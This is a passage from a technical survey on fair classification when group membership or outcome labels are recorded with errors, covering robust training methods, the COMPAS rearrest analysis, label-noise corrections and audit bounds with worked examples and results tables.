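In the running example with 5% errors in each recorded group, the worst weights for group 0 give each rejected positive in recorded group 1 a 50% chance of belonging to group 0, and lower that chance to 86% for each accepted positive in recorded group 0. In expectation, this adds 50 rejected people to group 0 and removes 50 accepted ones, so the group's true positive rate is 300/500, or 0.60.

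The total variation ball gives the same 0.60 here if its radius covers features and labels together, but the two methods differ at higher error rates. With 30% errors, recorded group 1 includes 300 people who belong to group 0, but only 100 rejected positives. The linear program enforces that limit and gives a lowest possible rate of 0.17. A distribution in the ball can put extra weight on the same few rejected people, which lowers the rate to 0.10. Soft assignments are therefore less cautious, and knowing which groups are mistaken for each other in the records can narrow the possibilities further.

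Training is harder because changing the classifier changes who is accepted, which changes the set of permissible weights. Wang and colleagues give an idealised algorithm and prove that it converges. After $T$ rounds, its loss and constraint violations exceed their targets by an amount proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, plus the error made in solving each round. Halving the $T^{-1/4}$ term takes 16 times as many rounds. The algorithm requires a subroutine that can solve a difficult non-convex problem, and produces a random mixture of classifiers instead of a single one.

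The paper's experiments use a simpler version without the convergence guarantee. It solves the linear program for the current classifier, makes one small change to the classifier, and updates the penalties. The paper proves no convergence result for the total variation method.

### Tests on Adult and credit-card defaults

The first experiment used the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people in three groups (white, Black and other), and required equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05. The second used data on 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, grouped by education, and required equalized odds with a tolerance of 0.03. Its positive label is a default, so "accepting" a client means predicting that they will default.

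The researchers randomly changed the recorded group of 10% to 50% of people, then trained linear classifiers. They measured violations on the true groups in test data, averaging over ten random splits. A violation of 0.02 means some group's rate is 0.02 beyond the tolerance, and a negative number means every group is within it.

When the model was trained with the true groups, enforcing fairness barely affected the error rate. On Adult, the error rate rose from 0.145 to 0.146, and the largest violation went from 0.023 to −0.047. On the credit data, the error rate stayed at 0.180, and the largest violation went from 0.026 to −0.011.

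As the noise increased, the naive models' error rates stayed similar, but their violations on the true groups grew. They always met the constraints on the recorded groups. Both robust methods met the constraints on the true groups on average, apart from a few small violations within one standard error of zero, but their error rates rose.

| Data | Noise | Total variation: error | Total variation: violation | Soft assignments: error | Soft assignments: violation |
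|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 0.152 | 0.002 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| Adult | 20% | 0.200 | −0.045 | 0.157 | −0.048 |
| Adult | 30% | 0.216 | −0.044 | 0.158 | 0.002 |
| Adult | 40% | 0.209 | −0.019 | 0.188 | −0.016 |
| Adult | 50% | 0.219 | −0.030 | 0.218 | 0.004 |
| Credit | 10% | 0.206 | −0.006 | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| Credit | 20% | 0.209 | −0.008 | 0.182 | 0.004 |
| Credit | 30% | 0.212 | −0.006 | 0.198 | −0.025 |
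| Credit | 40% | 0.210 | −0.017 | 0.213 | −0.028 |
| Credit | 50% | 0.211 | −0.015 | 0.211 | −0.014 |

These error rates look higher when compared with those of a classifier that always predicts the negative class. About 24% of people in Adult earn over $50,000 and about 22% of the credit-card clients defaulted, so this classifier has error rates of about 0.24 and 0.22. Its true and false positive rates are zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly. On Adult, the unconstrained model's error rate is about 0.094 lower. At 50% noise, both robust methods keep less than a quarter of that improvement on Adult and about a quarter of the corresponding improvement on the credit data.

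Soft assignments offer a much better trade-off than the total variation method at low noise. At 20% noise on Adult, soft assignments keep almost 90% of the improvement, while the total variation method keeps about 40%. On the credit data, the total variation method loses most of the improvement even at 10% noise.

Part of the reason is that every noise level in these tests exceeded the tolerance. If enforced exactly, the total variation constraint then rules out nearly every useful classifier. An Adult model that finds at most 5% of the high earners has an error rate of at least 0.227. All the trained models had lower error rates, so they almost certainly did not meet the exact constraint. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that the models met their robust constraints on test data. The most likely explanation is that the gradient steps found bad distributions but not the worst ones.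 The researchers also replaced the constraints with smooth approximations during training and allowed these some extra slack.

The noise also broke the condition in Lemma 1. Only about 10% of people in Adult are Black, so at 10% noise about a third of those recorded as Black belong to another group. A radius of 0.10 is therefore too small to guarantee coverage. The models could still satisfy the true constraints because random errors are far from the worst case. The experiments show that the methods work under fairly benign noise, but they don't test the adversarial noise that the methods are meant to withstand.

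### Ordinary fair classifiers under the same kind of noise

Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers, including both robust methods, while flipping recorded sex at rates from 10% to 90%. The soft assignments method had poor accuracy throughout, and its results varied widely between runs even without noise. The total variation method was more stable but also had poor accuracy on at least some of the data sets. Both methods gave sex more weight than any other feature, which the researchers suggest may help explain the poor results.

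Two of the four classifiers that did consistently well were ordinary methods. One reweights the training examples to remove imbalances between combinations of group and label. The other, exponentiated gradient reduction, turns fair classification into a series of classification problems in which different mistakes carry different penalties.

The shrinkage formula may explain this. When errors are independent of the decision, a method that eliminates the recorded gap between two groups also eliminates the true gap, unless the noise is so heavy that the recorded groups contain no information about the true ones. Robust training therefore has little to add with such errors.

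Methods that only penalise unfairness can fail at much lower noise levels. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a fair classifier that uses such a penalty and was not designed for noisy group labels. In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the difference in acceptance rates between groups was 52.8 percentage points without fairness training. Fairness training reduced it to 28.3 points when 10% of the group labels were wrong, but did not reduce it when 30% were wrong (53.1 points). The noise probably weakened the penalty until accuracy outweighed it.

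### Resampling incomplete group data

Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, build the set of possibilities from the data instead of from a known error rate. Their method, Bootstrap-S, draws several random subsamples of the people whose group is on record and requires the classifier to meet the fairness limit on each subsample and on the full set. It also works for regression and for continuous attributes, such as the percentage of a community's residents of a particular race.

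The idea comes from a special case with an exact solution, in which all variables follow a normal distribution and the fairness criterion is demographic parity. A single vector then summarises how the features relate to the sensitive attribute. The robust version requires fairness for every vector within a stated distance of the estimated one. In simulations with some attributes missing at random, the robust version never violated the fairness limit. Bootstrap-S violated it less often than the naive method did, and using more subsamples reduced its violations further.

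The robust model sometimes lost little or no accuracy. In an example from the shorter conference version, *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, it lost almost none once about 350 people had a recorded attribute. This can happen when the features that predict the outcome are only weakly related to the sensitive attribute, so that the best predictor stays the same across a range of possible relationships.

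On Adult, Shah and colleagues revealed the sensitive attribute for fewer than 1% of people. The naive method could not get below a certain level of unfairness, however strict the limit on unfairness was. With five subsamples, Bootstrap-S usually came close to the fairness of a model trained on everyone's true attributes, while predicting nearly as well. They tested both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but the theoretical guarantee covers only demographic parity with normally distributed data.

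Resampling suits missing data better than wrong data, because a systematic mistake appears in every subsample. But Bootstrap-S also helped in a test on crime data with random noise added to the attribute, probably because extra constraints make the limit stricter in practice.

### Fairness in ranking, and an estimate of the noise rate

Some classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off later. A common measure of such a score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the total variation method to this measure. It requires the AUC to be close to the overall AUC for every pairing of one group's positives with the same or another group's negatives. Equal AUCs do not guarantee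 equal true and false positive rates at any cut-off, so this goal differs from equalized odds.

Theorem 1 and Lemma 1 also hold for pairs of people instead of individuals. A pair is mislabeled if either person's recorded group is wrong, so the radius nearly doubles. If group errors are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, the radius for pairs is $1-0.95^2$, or 0.0975.

On the Adult dataset, Wu and colleagues flipped the recorded gender of 10% to 50% of people. At 50%, the largest difference between a group's AUC and the overall AUC was 0.032 with their method, about 0.037 with two earlier fairness methods, and 0.077 with no fairness constraint. But when half of all genders are flipped at random, the recorded gender carries no information about the true one. Their method did just as well at 50% noise as at 10%, where the difference was 0.033, so most of its advantage over unconstrained training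 must have come from something other than the group labels.

The tests on deepfake detectors, which distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones, give clearer evidence that the robust part of the training helps. Removing only that part raised the largest AUC difference from 0.014 to 0.017 on one data set and from 0.014 to 0.029 on another.

Those tests needed an estimate of how often the gender labels were wrong, but the faces didn't belong to real people whose gender could be checked. The researchers instead used CLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text matches an image. For a face labelled as a woman, they compared the image with two descriptions, one of a photo of a woman and one of a photo without a woman. If the second matched at least as well, they counted the label as wrong. This gave an estimated error rate of about 2%.

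As a check, Wu and colleagues trained detectors with radii from 0.01 to 0.05 and found the smallest AUC difference at 0.02. They take this as confirmation of the estimate, but it shows only which setting worked best on one test set. CLIP may also make the same mistakes as the model that produced the labels, so the two could agree on a wrong answer. For tabular data such as Adult, Wu and colleagues offer no way to estimate the noise rate, which they name as a limitation.

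## Wrong outcome labels: arrests as a measure of reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among people with no new arrest, the score had rated Black defendants high-risk significantly more often than white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated white defendants low-risk more often. If "accepting" a defendant means rating them high-risk, both the true positive rate and the false positive rate were higher for Black defendants, so the score failed equalized odds. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

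Both sides used rearrest as the label in place of reoffending. Police never solve many crimes, and they sometimes arrest people who committed none.

Using arrests to measure reoffending affects comparisons between races if the chance of arrest after a crime differs by race. Fogliato and colleagues review the evidence, all of it from before 2020. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major cause of differences in arrest rates. For lesser offences, which account for most arrests, they see reason to believe that the chance of arrest does differ by race. The evidence is strongest for drug crimes. In surveys, white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

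### How label errors change the measured rates

For group $a$, let $b_a$ be the base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive. Let $e^+_a$ be the share of people with a positive true label whose recorded label is negative, and $e^-_a$ the share of people with a negative true label whose recorded label is positive. We assume for now that, among people with the same group and true label, the classifier's average prediction is the same whether or not the recorded label is correct.

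The recorded positives then come from two sources. A share $b_a(1-e^+_a)$ of the group are true positives, whom the classifier accepts at the true positive rate. A share $(1-b_a)e^-_a$ are true negatives, whom it accepts at the false positive rate. The measured true positive rate is the average over both:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a=\frac{b_a(1-e^+_a)\,\mathrm{TPR}_a+(1-b_a)\,e^-_a\,\mathrm{FPR}_a}{b_a(1-e^+_a)+(1-b_a)\,e^-_a}.$$

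Suppose two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.80, a false positive rate of 0.20 and a base rate of one half. One group's labels are all correct, but in the other, 20% of the people who are actually negative are labeled positive. If that second group has 1,000 people, 600 are labeled positive, of whom 500 are actually positive and 100 are actually negative. The classifier predicts positive for 400 of the 500 and 20 of the 100, so the group's measured true positive rate is 420/600, or 0.70. An audit using these labels would find a gap of 0.10 between the groups, even though their actual true positive rates are equal.

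The same errors can hide a real gap. If the correctly labelled group has a true positive rate of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the measured rate is 0.70 in both groups. The measured false positive rates are both 0.20, so the classifier appears to satisfy equalized odds exactly, although its true gap is 0.10.

Missed arrests have a different effect. If 20% of one group's reoffenders are labeled negative and there are no other errors, the group's measured true positive rate stays at 0.80, but its measured false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.30. This is because the recorded negatives now include 100 reoffenders, 80 of whom the classifier rates high-risk.

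A comparison between groups can be wrong even when labels flip at the same rate in both. Suppose the only label errors are that 20% of true negatives in each group are recorded as positive, and the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups will then have measured true positive rates of 0.70 and 0.61. The measured rates differ because mislabelled people make up a larger share of the recorded positives in the group with the lower base rate.

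In the running example, the recorded true positive rates were 0.80 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 0. If group 1's labels are correct but 20% of group 0's true negatives have a positive label, then 125 of group 0's 500 recorded positives are actually negative. Measured against the correct labels, group 0's true positive rate is 0.88, which is higher than group 1's.

### Hidden reoffenders and the COMPAS findings

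Fogliato and colleagues asked how many hidden reoffenders, people who committed a new crime but were not rearrested, would be enough to change the conclusions about COMPAS. For simplicity, their main analysis assumed no false arrests and correct labels for Black defendants. All the hidden reoffenders are then white, and their number can be read as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with Black defendants. The analysis allows any pattern of scores among the hidden reoffenders, so it does not need the assumption behind the formula above.

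Let $\alpha$ be the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. Let $h$ and $l$ be the shares with no new arrest whom the score rated high-risk and low-risk. If $\alpha$ is no larger than either, the true false positive rate lies between two limits:

$$\frac{h-\alpha}{h+l-\alpha}\ \le\ \mathrm{FPR}\ \le\ \frac{h}{h+l-\alpha}.$$

The false positive rate is lowest if every hidden reoffender had a high-risk score, and highest if none did. The true positive rate has similar limits, because hidden reoffenders count as actual positives. With 50 hidden reoffenders in group 0 of the running example, the group's true positive rate is between 0.64 and 0.73 and its false positive rate is between 0.06 and 0.17.

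If up to 50 labels in each recorded group could be wrong, in either direction and in any pattern, the true-positive-rate gap could reach 0.25. The same number of wrong group entries allowed a gap of up to 0.30. An auditor who doubts both the groups and the labels needs a larger ambiguity set, such as a Wasserstein set in which both can change.

ProPublica's finding of racial gaps in error rates holds up fairly well even if arrests miss some reoffending. White defendants had a measured false positive rate of 0.23 and a true positive rate of 0.52. The actual gap in false positive rates is smaller than the measured one only if fewer than 23% of the white defendants who reoffended without being arrested received high-risk scores. The actual gap in true positive rates is smaller only if more than 52% of them did. These conditions can't both hold, and if the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps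 are larger than ProPublica measured.

Some commentators had dismissed the gaps in error rates as a by-product of Black defendants' higher rearrest rate. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, the two races would have reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues found that most patterns of hidden reoffending at that level would widen the gaps, and none would make both error rates equal across the two races.

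The evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is much more fragile. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail the standard calibration test, depending on which defendants they were, and at 7% it might fail regardless. Another test compares rearrest rates at each score from 1 to 10. COMPAS would fail it with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8, where rearrest rates already differed most between the races. Spreading them more evenly across the scores raised the number only to 30.

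Label errors could also make an unbiased risk score look biased. The researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. They calculated that the discrepancy could disappear if 1,001 white offenders, only 6.9% of white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might therefore introduce a bias instead of correcting one.

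These are extreme cases. In the simulations, hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores, so the true effect is probably smaller than the bounds allow.

### Enforcing fairness on biased labels

Training on such labels can do more damage than auditing with them. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) describe an invented problem in which two yes-or-no features divide people into four types. One group's labels are all correct, and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. The classifier uses the features but not group membership. The table compares the classifier that is most accurate on the recorded labels with the most accurate one that also has equal true positive rates across the two groups, as measured on those labels.

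| | No constraint | Equal recorded true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group with correct labels | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy, group with wrong labels | 83% | 83% |
| Gap in true positive rates, recorded labels | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates, true labels | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gap in false positive rates, true labels | 0 | 0.50 |

The constraint removes the gap in the recorded data, but the true equalized-odds gap rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Predictions for the correctly labelled group become no more accurate than a coin toss, and predictions for the other group do not improve.

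Wang, Liu and Levy prove a more general result for two groups that are identical except that one has random label errors at the same rate in both directions. If a classifier treats the groups alike and has equal recorded true positive rates, it must accept people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative at the same rate, which makes it useless. The noisy group's recorded positives include some people whose true label is negative, and any classifier that can distinguish them will accept them less often, which lowers that group's recorded true positive rate.

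They found a milder version of this on the Adult dataset after flipping 30% of women's labels and none of men's. Requiring equal true positive rates raised the false positive rate for men from 47% to 84%. Men's accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, although all their labels were correct. Giving every man the same prediction would have been about 69% accurate.

The paper also gives a formula for the true gap that remains after a developer equalizes both recorded rates. Its conclusion that unequal flip rates usually leave a gap is sound, but the formula is unreliable. The formula assumes that the decision is unrelated to the true label once the recorded label is known, on the grounds that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But the classifier decides from people's features, which in the paper's model of label errors are related to the recorded label only through the true label. In the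 example of a hidden gap above, the formula gives a gap of 0.10 in false positive rates and none in true positive rates, when the true gap is only in true positive rates.

### Correcting the loss and the constraints

Wang, Liu and Levy propose replacing the training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, with one that has the right value on average despite the label errors. If $\ell_+$ is the penalty for a prediction when the label is positive and $\ell_-$ the penalty when it is negative, the corrected penalties for recorded positives and negatives are

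$$\tilde\ell_+=\frac{(1-e^-_a)\,\ell_+-e^+_a\,\ell_-}{1-e^+_a-e^-_a},\qquad \tilde\ell_-=\frac{(1-e^+_a)\,\ell_--e^-_a\,\ell_+}{1-e^+_a-e^-_a}.$$

In the group where 20% of true negatives have a positive label, recorded positives keep their ordinary penalty, and each recorded negative counts as 1.25 negatives and −0.25 positives. For every 80 true negatives recorded correctly, another 20 are wrongly recorded as positive. The weights restore the total to 100 negatives (80 × 1.25) and cancel the 20 wrongly recorded positives (80 × −0.25).

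The fairness constraint needs a correction too, but the paper derives its version from the doubtful assumption. For the true positive rate, it uses

$$(1-e^+_a)\,\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a+e^+_a\,\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_a.$$

With $e^+_a=0$ this leaves the misleading 0.70 unchanged. Inverting the formula for the measured rate gives a constraint that does work under the paper's model of label errors. Let $n^+_a$ and $n^-_a$ be the numbers of recorded positives and negatives in the group, and $k^+_a$ and $k^-_a$ the numbers of each whom the classifier accepts. Then

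$$\mathrm{TPR}_a=\frac{(1-e^-_a)\,k^+_a-e^-_a\,k^-_a}{(1-e^-_a)\,n^+_a-e^-_a\,n^-_a}.$$

In the example this is $(0.8\times420-0.2\times80)/(0.8\times600-0.2\times400)$, or 320/400, which recovers the true rate of 0.80.

Another version of the method, group-weighted peer loss, penalises a classifier for agreeing with the labels by chance. It compares each prediction's ordinary loss with the loss when one random person's features are paired with another's label. For balanced classes it needs only the sum of each group's two flip rates, but its fairness constraints depend on the same assumption.

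The researchers tested both versions after randomly flipping labels in the training data at rates that differed by group. The table shows results on the unaltered test labels for Adult, grouped by sex, and for COMPAS arrest data, split into four groups by race and sex.

| Training | Adult: gap | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.005 | 0.838 | 0.059 | 0.660 |
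| Flipped labels, no correction | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.129 | 0.537 |
| Corrected loss, known flip rates | 0.015 | 0.812 | 0.009 | 0.657 |
| Corrected loss, estimated flip rates | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.025 | 0.588 |
| Peer loss, known flip rates | 0.012 | 0.770 | 0.014 | 0.603 |
| Peer loss, estimated flip rates | 0.017 | 0.751 | 0.014 | 0.576 |

Both versions reduced the gap, but on Adult a classifier that gives everybody the majority label is right about 76% of the time and has no gap. Only the corrected loss with known flip rates clearly did better than that. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, the corrected loss increased the gap from 0.027 to 0.118. It also did slightly worse than no correction on Adult when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of women's labels and none of men's. These results don't show how well a correctly inverted constraint would perform. *GFLC* (2025) instead corrects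 the labels themselves, though its goal is demographic parity.

The "true" labels in the COMPAS test were still arrests, so the experiment shows whether a method can undo added errors, but not whether it brings the classifier closer to equal error rates for reoffending.

### Proxies and misleading measurements

The effect of biased labels also depends on how well the other features predict group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment in which the researchers changed positive training labels to negative in the disadvantaged group, then measured the true-positive-rate gap against the original labels. They measured how well the other features predicted the group by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

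| Data | Group | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, no flips | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment | Ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

When the features reveal the group, a model can learn to reject the group's members and reproduce the bias in the labels. Otherwise, the label errors lower the true positive rate in both groups. The changes for employment and COMPAS were not statistically significant, but a stable gap between the groups doesn't show that the label errors are harmless.

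When 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were flipped, excluding the group from the training data gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Collecting more data on a group therefore does not reliably reduce the gap if the group's labels are biased.

The tests above compared models against the original labels, which a developer with biased records usually doesn't have. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how misleading an audit can be without them. They trained models to outline faces in photographs and shrank the hand-drawn outlines for some of the women. They scored each model by the overlap between predicted and drawn outlines, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. When 50% of the women had altered outlines, the biased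 labels overstated the gap between men and women, giving 11.4 points instead of the 5.5 measured against the correct outlines. At 75%, they understated it, giving 10.0 points instead of 17.0.

This measure differs from equalized odds, but the researchers also tried training with a penalty for unequal pixel-level true and false positive rates, calculated from the altered outlines. With half of the women's outlines altered, the true gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. Their own method cut the gap to 0.5 points by learning each group's style of outline separately and then applying the men's style to everyone. This method works only if the developer can identify a group with better labels.

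### Outcomes observed only after acceptance

A court can't observe whether a defendant in jail would have reoffended if released, just as a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that auditing only the cases with known outcomes makes equal opportunity meaningless. Everybody in those data was accepted, so the measured true positive rate is 1 in every group and the gap is always zero, even if the lender rejected nearly all the creditworthy applicants in one group.

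The study simulated a lender that makes repeated decisions about people with credit scores from 1 to 10. Three fairness methods that relied on accepted applicants ended with average true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about the same as the 0.38 of a lender that only maximised its returns. The study's own method predicts the missing outcomes and lends to some uncertain applicants to learn more. Its gap was 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a lender that knew every true outcome. However, it gained about 60% less on its starting funds than the lenders with large gaps.

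The method's guarantee holds only if every type of applicant the lender might reject had some chance of acceptance in the past. A version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance still kept the gap at 0.05. A bank might agree to make some risky loans to gather data, but releasing defendants for that purpose would be much harder to justify.

### Why the records don't reveal the flip rates

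Correcting for label errors requires knowing the flip rates, which usually can't be estimated from the recorded data alone. For each group, an auditor sees the share of people with each combination of decision and recorded label. These four shares add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the base rate, the true and false positive rates, and the two flip rates.

In the worked example, the noisy group had 420 acceptances among 600 recorded positives and 80 among 400 recorded negatives. It may be that every label is correct and the true positive rate is 0.70, or that 100 of the 600 are really negative and the rate is 0.80. Both explanations produce the same table, so collecting more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

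Even among people with the same features, the rearrest rate doesn't determine the reoffending rate. If there are no false arrests, the rearrest rate is the reoffending rate multiplied by the chance that a reoffender is caught. A rearrest rate of 30% could mean that 30% reoffended and police caught them all, or that 60% reoffended and police caught half.

Estimating the flip rates therefore takes an extra assumption. A common one is that people with certain features are sure to reoffend, so any of them without a new arrest must have reoffended and escaped arrest. Fogliato and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, along with the stronger assumption that features determine exactly who reoffends. They also assumed that all reoffenders of the same race were equally likely to escape arrest. Under the weaker assumption, they estimated with four types of model that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and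 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders escaped arrest. Under the stronger one, the estimates were 54% to 55% and 42% to 44%, respectively. They trusted neither set of estimates, since the assumptions probably don't hold and the models were right only about 66% of the time.

Wang, Liu and Levy estimate flip rates by training a model on the recorded labels and looking for people whose labels contradict its confident predictions. This can work when an experimenter has flipped labels at random, but a correct label may also contradict the prediction because the person is unusual. When they applied the method to Adult without adding any errors, the gap rose from 0.005 to between 0.035 and 0.038. Accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.770 with the corrected loss and to 0.812 with peer loss.

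Parikh and colleagues used a similar check to look for biased outlines. When they altered half of the women's outlines, the check marked 15.0% of the outlined area as suspect for women and about 3% for men. This kind of check is least reliable when the bias is most consistent. When they altered all the women's outlines, the signal weakened because the model had learned the altered style and its predictions no longer differed from the outlines.

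Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a clinical audit tool meant to distinguish disparities caused by wrong labels from those caused by the model. The tool replaces the features thought to act as proxies for a disadvantaged group with typical values from another group, and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how much more often the group's labels disagree with the predictions. It compares both measurements with those from a matched data set that has no added disparity, and attributes the disparity to the model if the first has increased more, or to the labels if the second has.

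On simulated patients, the tool correctly classified all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers gave it the wrong list of proxy features, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning. It also returns a single verdict, so it can't report that both causes are present. Real hospitals have no matched data set free of disparity, so the perfect score is hard to reproduce there.

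Fogliato and colleagues suggest supplementing court records with surveys in which people report their own offences and with research on wrongful arrests and convictions. These sources have errors too, but they could narrow the bounds by ruling out some values of the flip rates.

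## Wasserstein sets in which group and label can both change

The X-ray bounds assumed that the diagnoses were right, and the main analysis of hidden reoffenders assumed that the defendants' race was recorded correctly. An auditor may have reason to doubt both labels and groups. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds an ambiguity set in which people's groups, labels and features can all change, and weights each kind of change separately.

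### The price of changing a record

Turning a record with features $x$, group $a$ and label $y$ into one with features $x'$, group $a'$ and label $y'$ costs

$$c=\lVert x-x'\rVert+\kappa_A\,|a-a'|+\kappa_Y\,|y-y'|.$$

The first term is the distance the features move. Changing the group adds $\kappa_A$, and changing the label adds $\kappa_Y$. Taskesen and colleagues interpret each penalty as the auditor's trust in that column. An infinite penalty means full trust, because a Wasserstein set of finite radius then allows no changes to the column.

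The ambiguity set contains the distributions whose average transport cost from the recorded data is at most $\rho$ per record. If changing group has a cost of $\kappa_A=0.5$ and $\rho=0.025$, for example, up to 5% of people can change group if nothing else changes. A total variation set, like those used for the income and credit data, assigns the same cost to every change, large or small.

A cell is a combination of group and label, and the running example has four cells of 500 people each. Every distribution in the set must also have the same share of people in each cell as the recorded data. This restriction fixes the denominator of each true positive rate, so the rate depends linearly on the distribution and the worst case is much easier to compute. It also means that if someone leaves a cell, someone else has to enter it.

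### Exchanges in the running example

Suppose features can't change in the running example. The classifier decides from features alone, so it accepts the same 925 people however their groups and labels change. The table shows the largest true-positive-rate gap when up to 5% of the 2,000 records can have a wrong group, when up to 5% can have a wrong label, and when both kinds of error are allowed, each with its own 5% limit.

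| Records changed | Exchange | Group 1 rate | Group 0 rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 groups | 50 rejected positives move from group 1 to group 0, and 50 accepted positives move the other way | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 labels | In group 1, 50 rejected positives become negative, and 50 accepted negatives become positive | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 100 groups and 100 labels | Both of the above | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

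Swapping the groups of two records widens the gap twice as much as swapping the labels of two records. When a rejected positive in group 1 and an accepted positive in group 0 swap groups, group 1 gains an accepted positive and group 0 loses one, so the gap grows by 2/500, or 0.004. A label swap takes place within one group, so it changes only that group's true positive rate, and the gap grows by 0.002.

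The same exchanges among people with negative labels raise the false-positive-rate gap from 0.05 to 0.25 when only groups can change, 0.15 when only labels can change, and 0.35 when both can. The worst-case equalized-odds gap is therefore 0.40 when both group and label can be wrong.

Exchanges in the opposite direction favour group 0. With both budgets, group 0's true positive rate could be 0.20 higher than group 1's, so the auditor couldn't tell which group the classifier favours.

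When a label exchange gives an accepted person a positive label, that person no longer counts as a false positive, so any rise in a group's true positive rate comes with an equal fall in its false positive rate. The between-group differences in these rates, initially 0.10 and 0.05, therefore always add up to 0.15. If only labels can change, the equalized-odds gap can't fall below 0.075, however many labels are wrong.

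### Duality and the linear program

The running example can be solved by hand, but with real data the auditor has to search over infinitely many distributions, because each person's features could change to any value. Taskesen and colleagues use duality to replace the search for the worst distribution with a search for the smallest upper bound on the gap.

Write $p_{ay}$ for the share of people in group $a$ with label $y$. Give each accepted positive in group 1 a score $\phi$ of $1/p_{11}$, each accepted positive in group 0 a score of $-1/p_{01}$, and everyone else a score of zero. The average score is then exactly $\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0$. Its largest value over the ambiguity set equals

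$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \mu,\ \nu}\ \rho\lambda+\sum_{a,y}p_{ay}\,\mu_{ay}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i$$

subject to, for every record $i$ and everything it could become,

$$\nu_i\ \ge\ \phi(x,a,y)-\lambda\,c_i(x,a,y)-\mu_{ay}.$$

Here $c_i(x,a,y)$ is the cost of changing record $i$ into $(x,a,y)$, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and $\mu_{ay}$ is the penalty for placing a record in cell $(a,y)$, which can be negative. The highest score record $i$ can attain after subtracting these penalties is $\nu_i$. Any choice of penalties gives an upper bound on the difference, and the smallest such bound equals the worst-case difference.

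In the running example, let a change of group and a change of label each count as a distance of 0.5, let $\rho$ be 0.025, and keep the features fixed. The scores are 4 and −4. Set $\lambda=8$, subtract 2 from the scores of group 1's positives, add 2 to the scores of group 0's positives, and leave the other cells unchanged. Changing a record's group or label then cannot raise its score net of $\lambda$ times the distance. The average of the $\nu_i$ is 0.10, the cell adjustments cancel, and $\rho\lambda$ is 0.20. The total is 0.30, so no mixture of group and label changes within this budget is worse than changing the groups of 100 people.

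For a fixed classifier, a person's features matter only in determining which side of the decision boundary the person falls on. The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to six per record. Two cover a negative label, one for each group, and four cover a positive label, one for each combination of group and decision (accepted or rejected). With 2,000 records, this gives a linear program with 2,005 unknowns and 12,000 constraints.

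The auditor runs the program twice, once for $\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0$ and once for $\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1$. The larger result is the highest possible equal-opportunity gap. The lowest possible gap is zero unless one result is negative, in which case it is the absolute value of that result. In the running example, with at most 2% of labels wrong, the results are 0.14 and −0.06, so the gap lies between 0.06 and 0.14.

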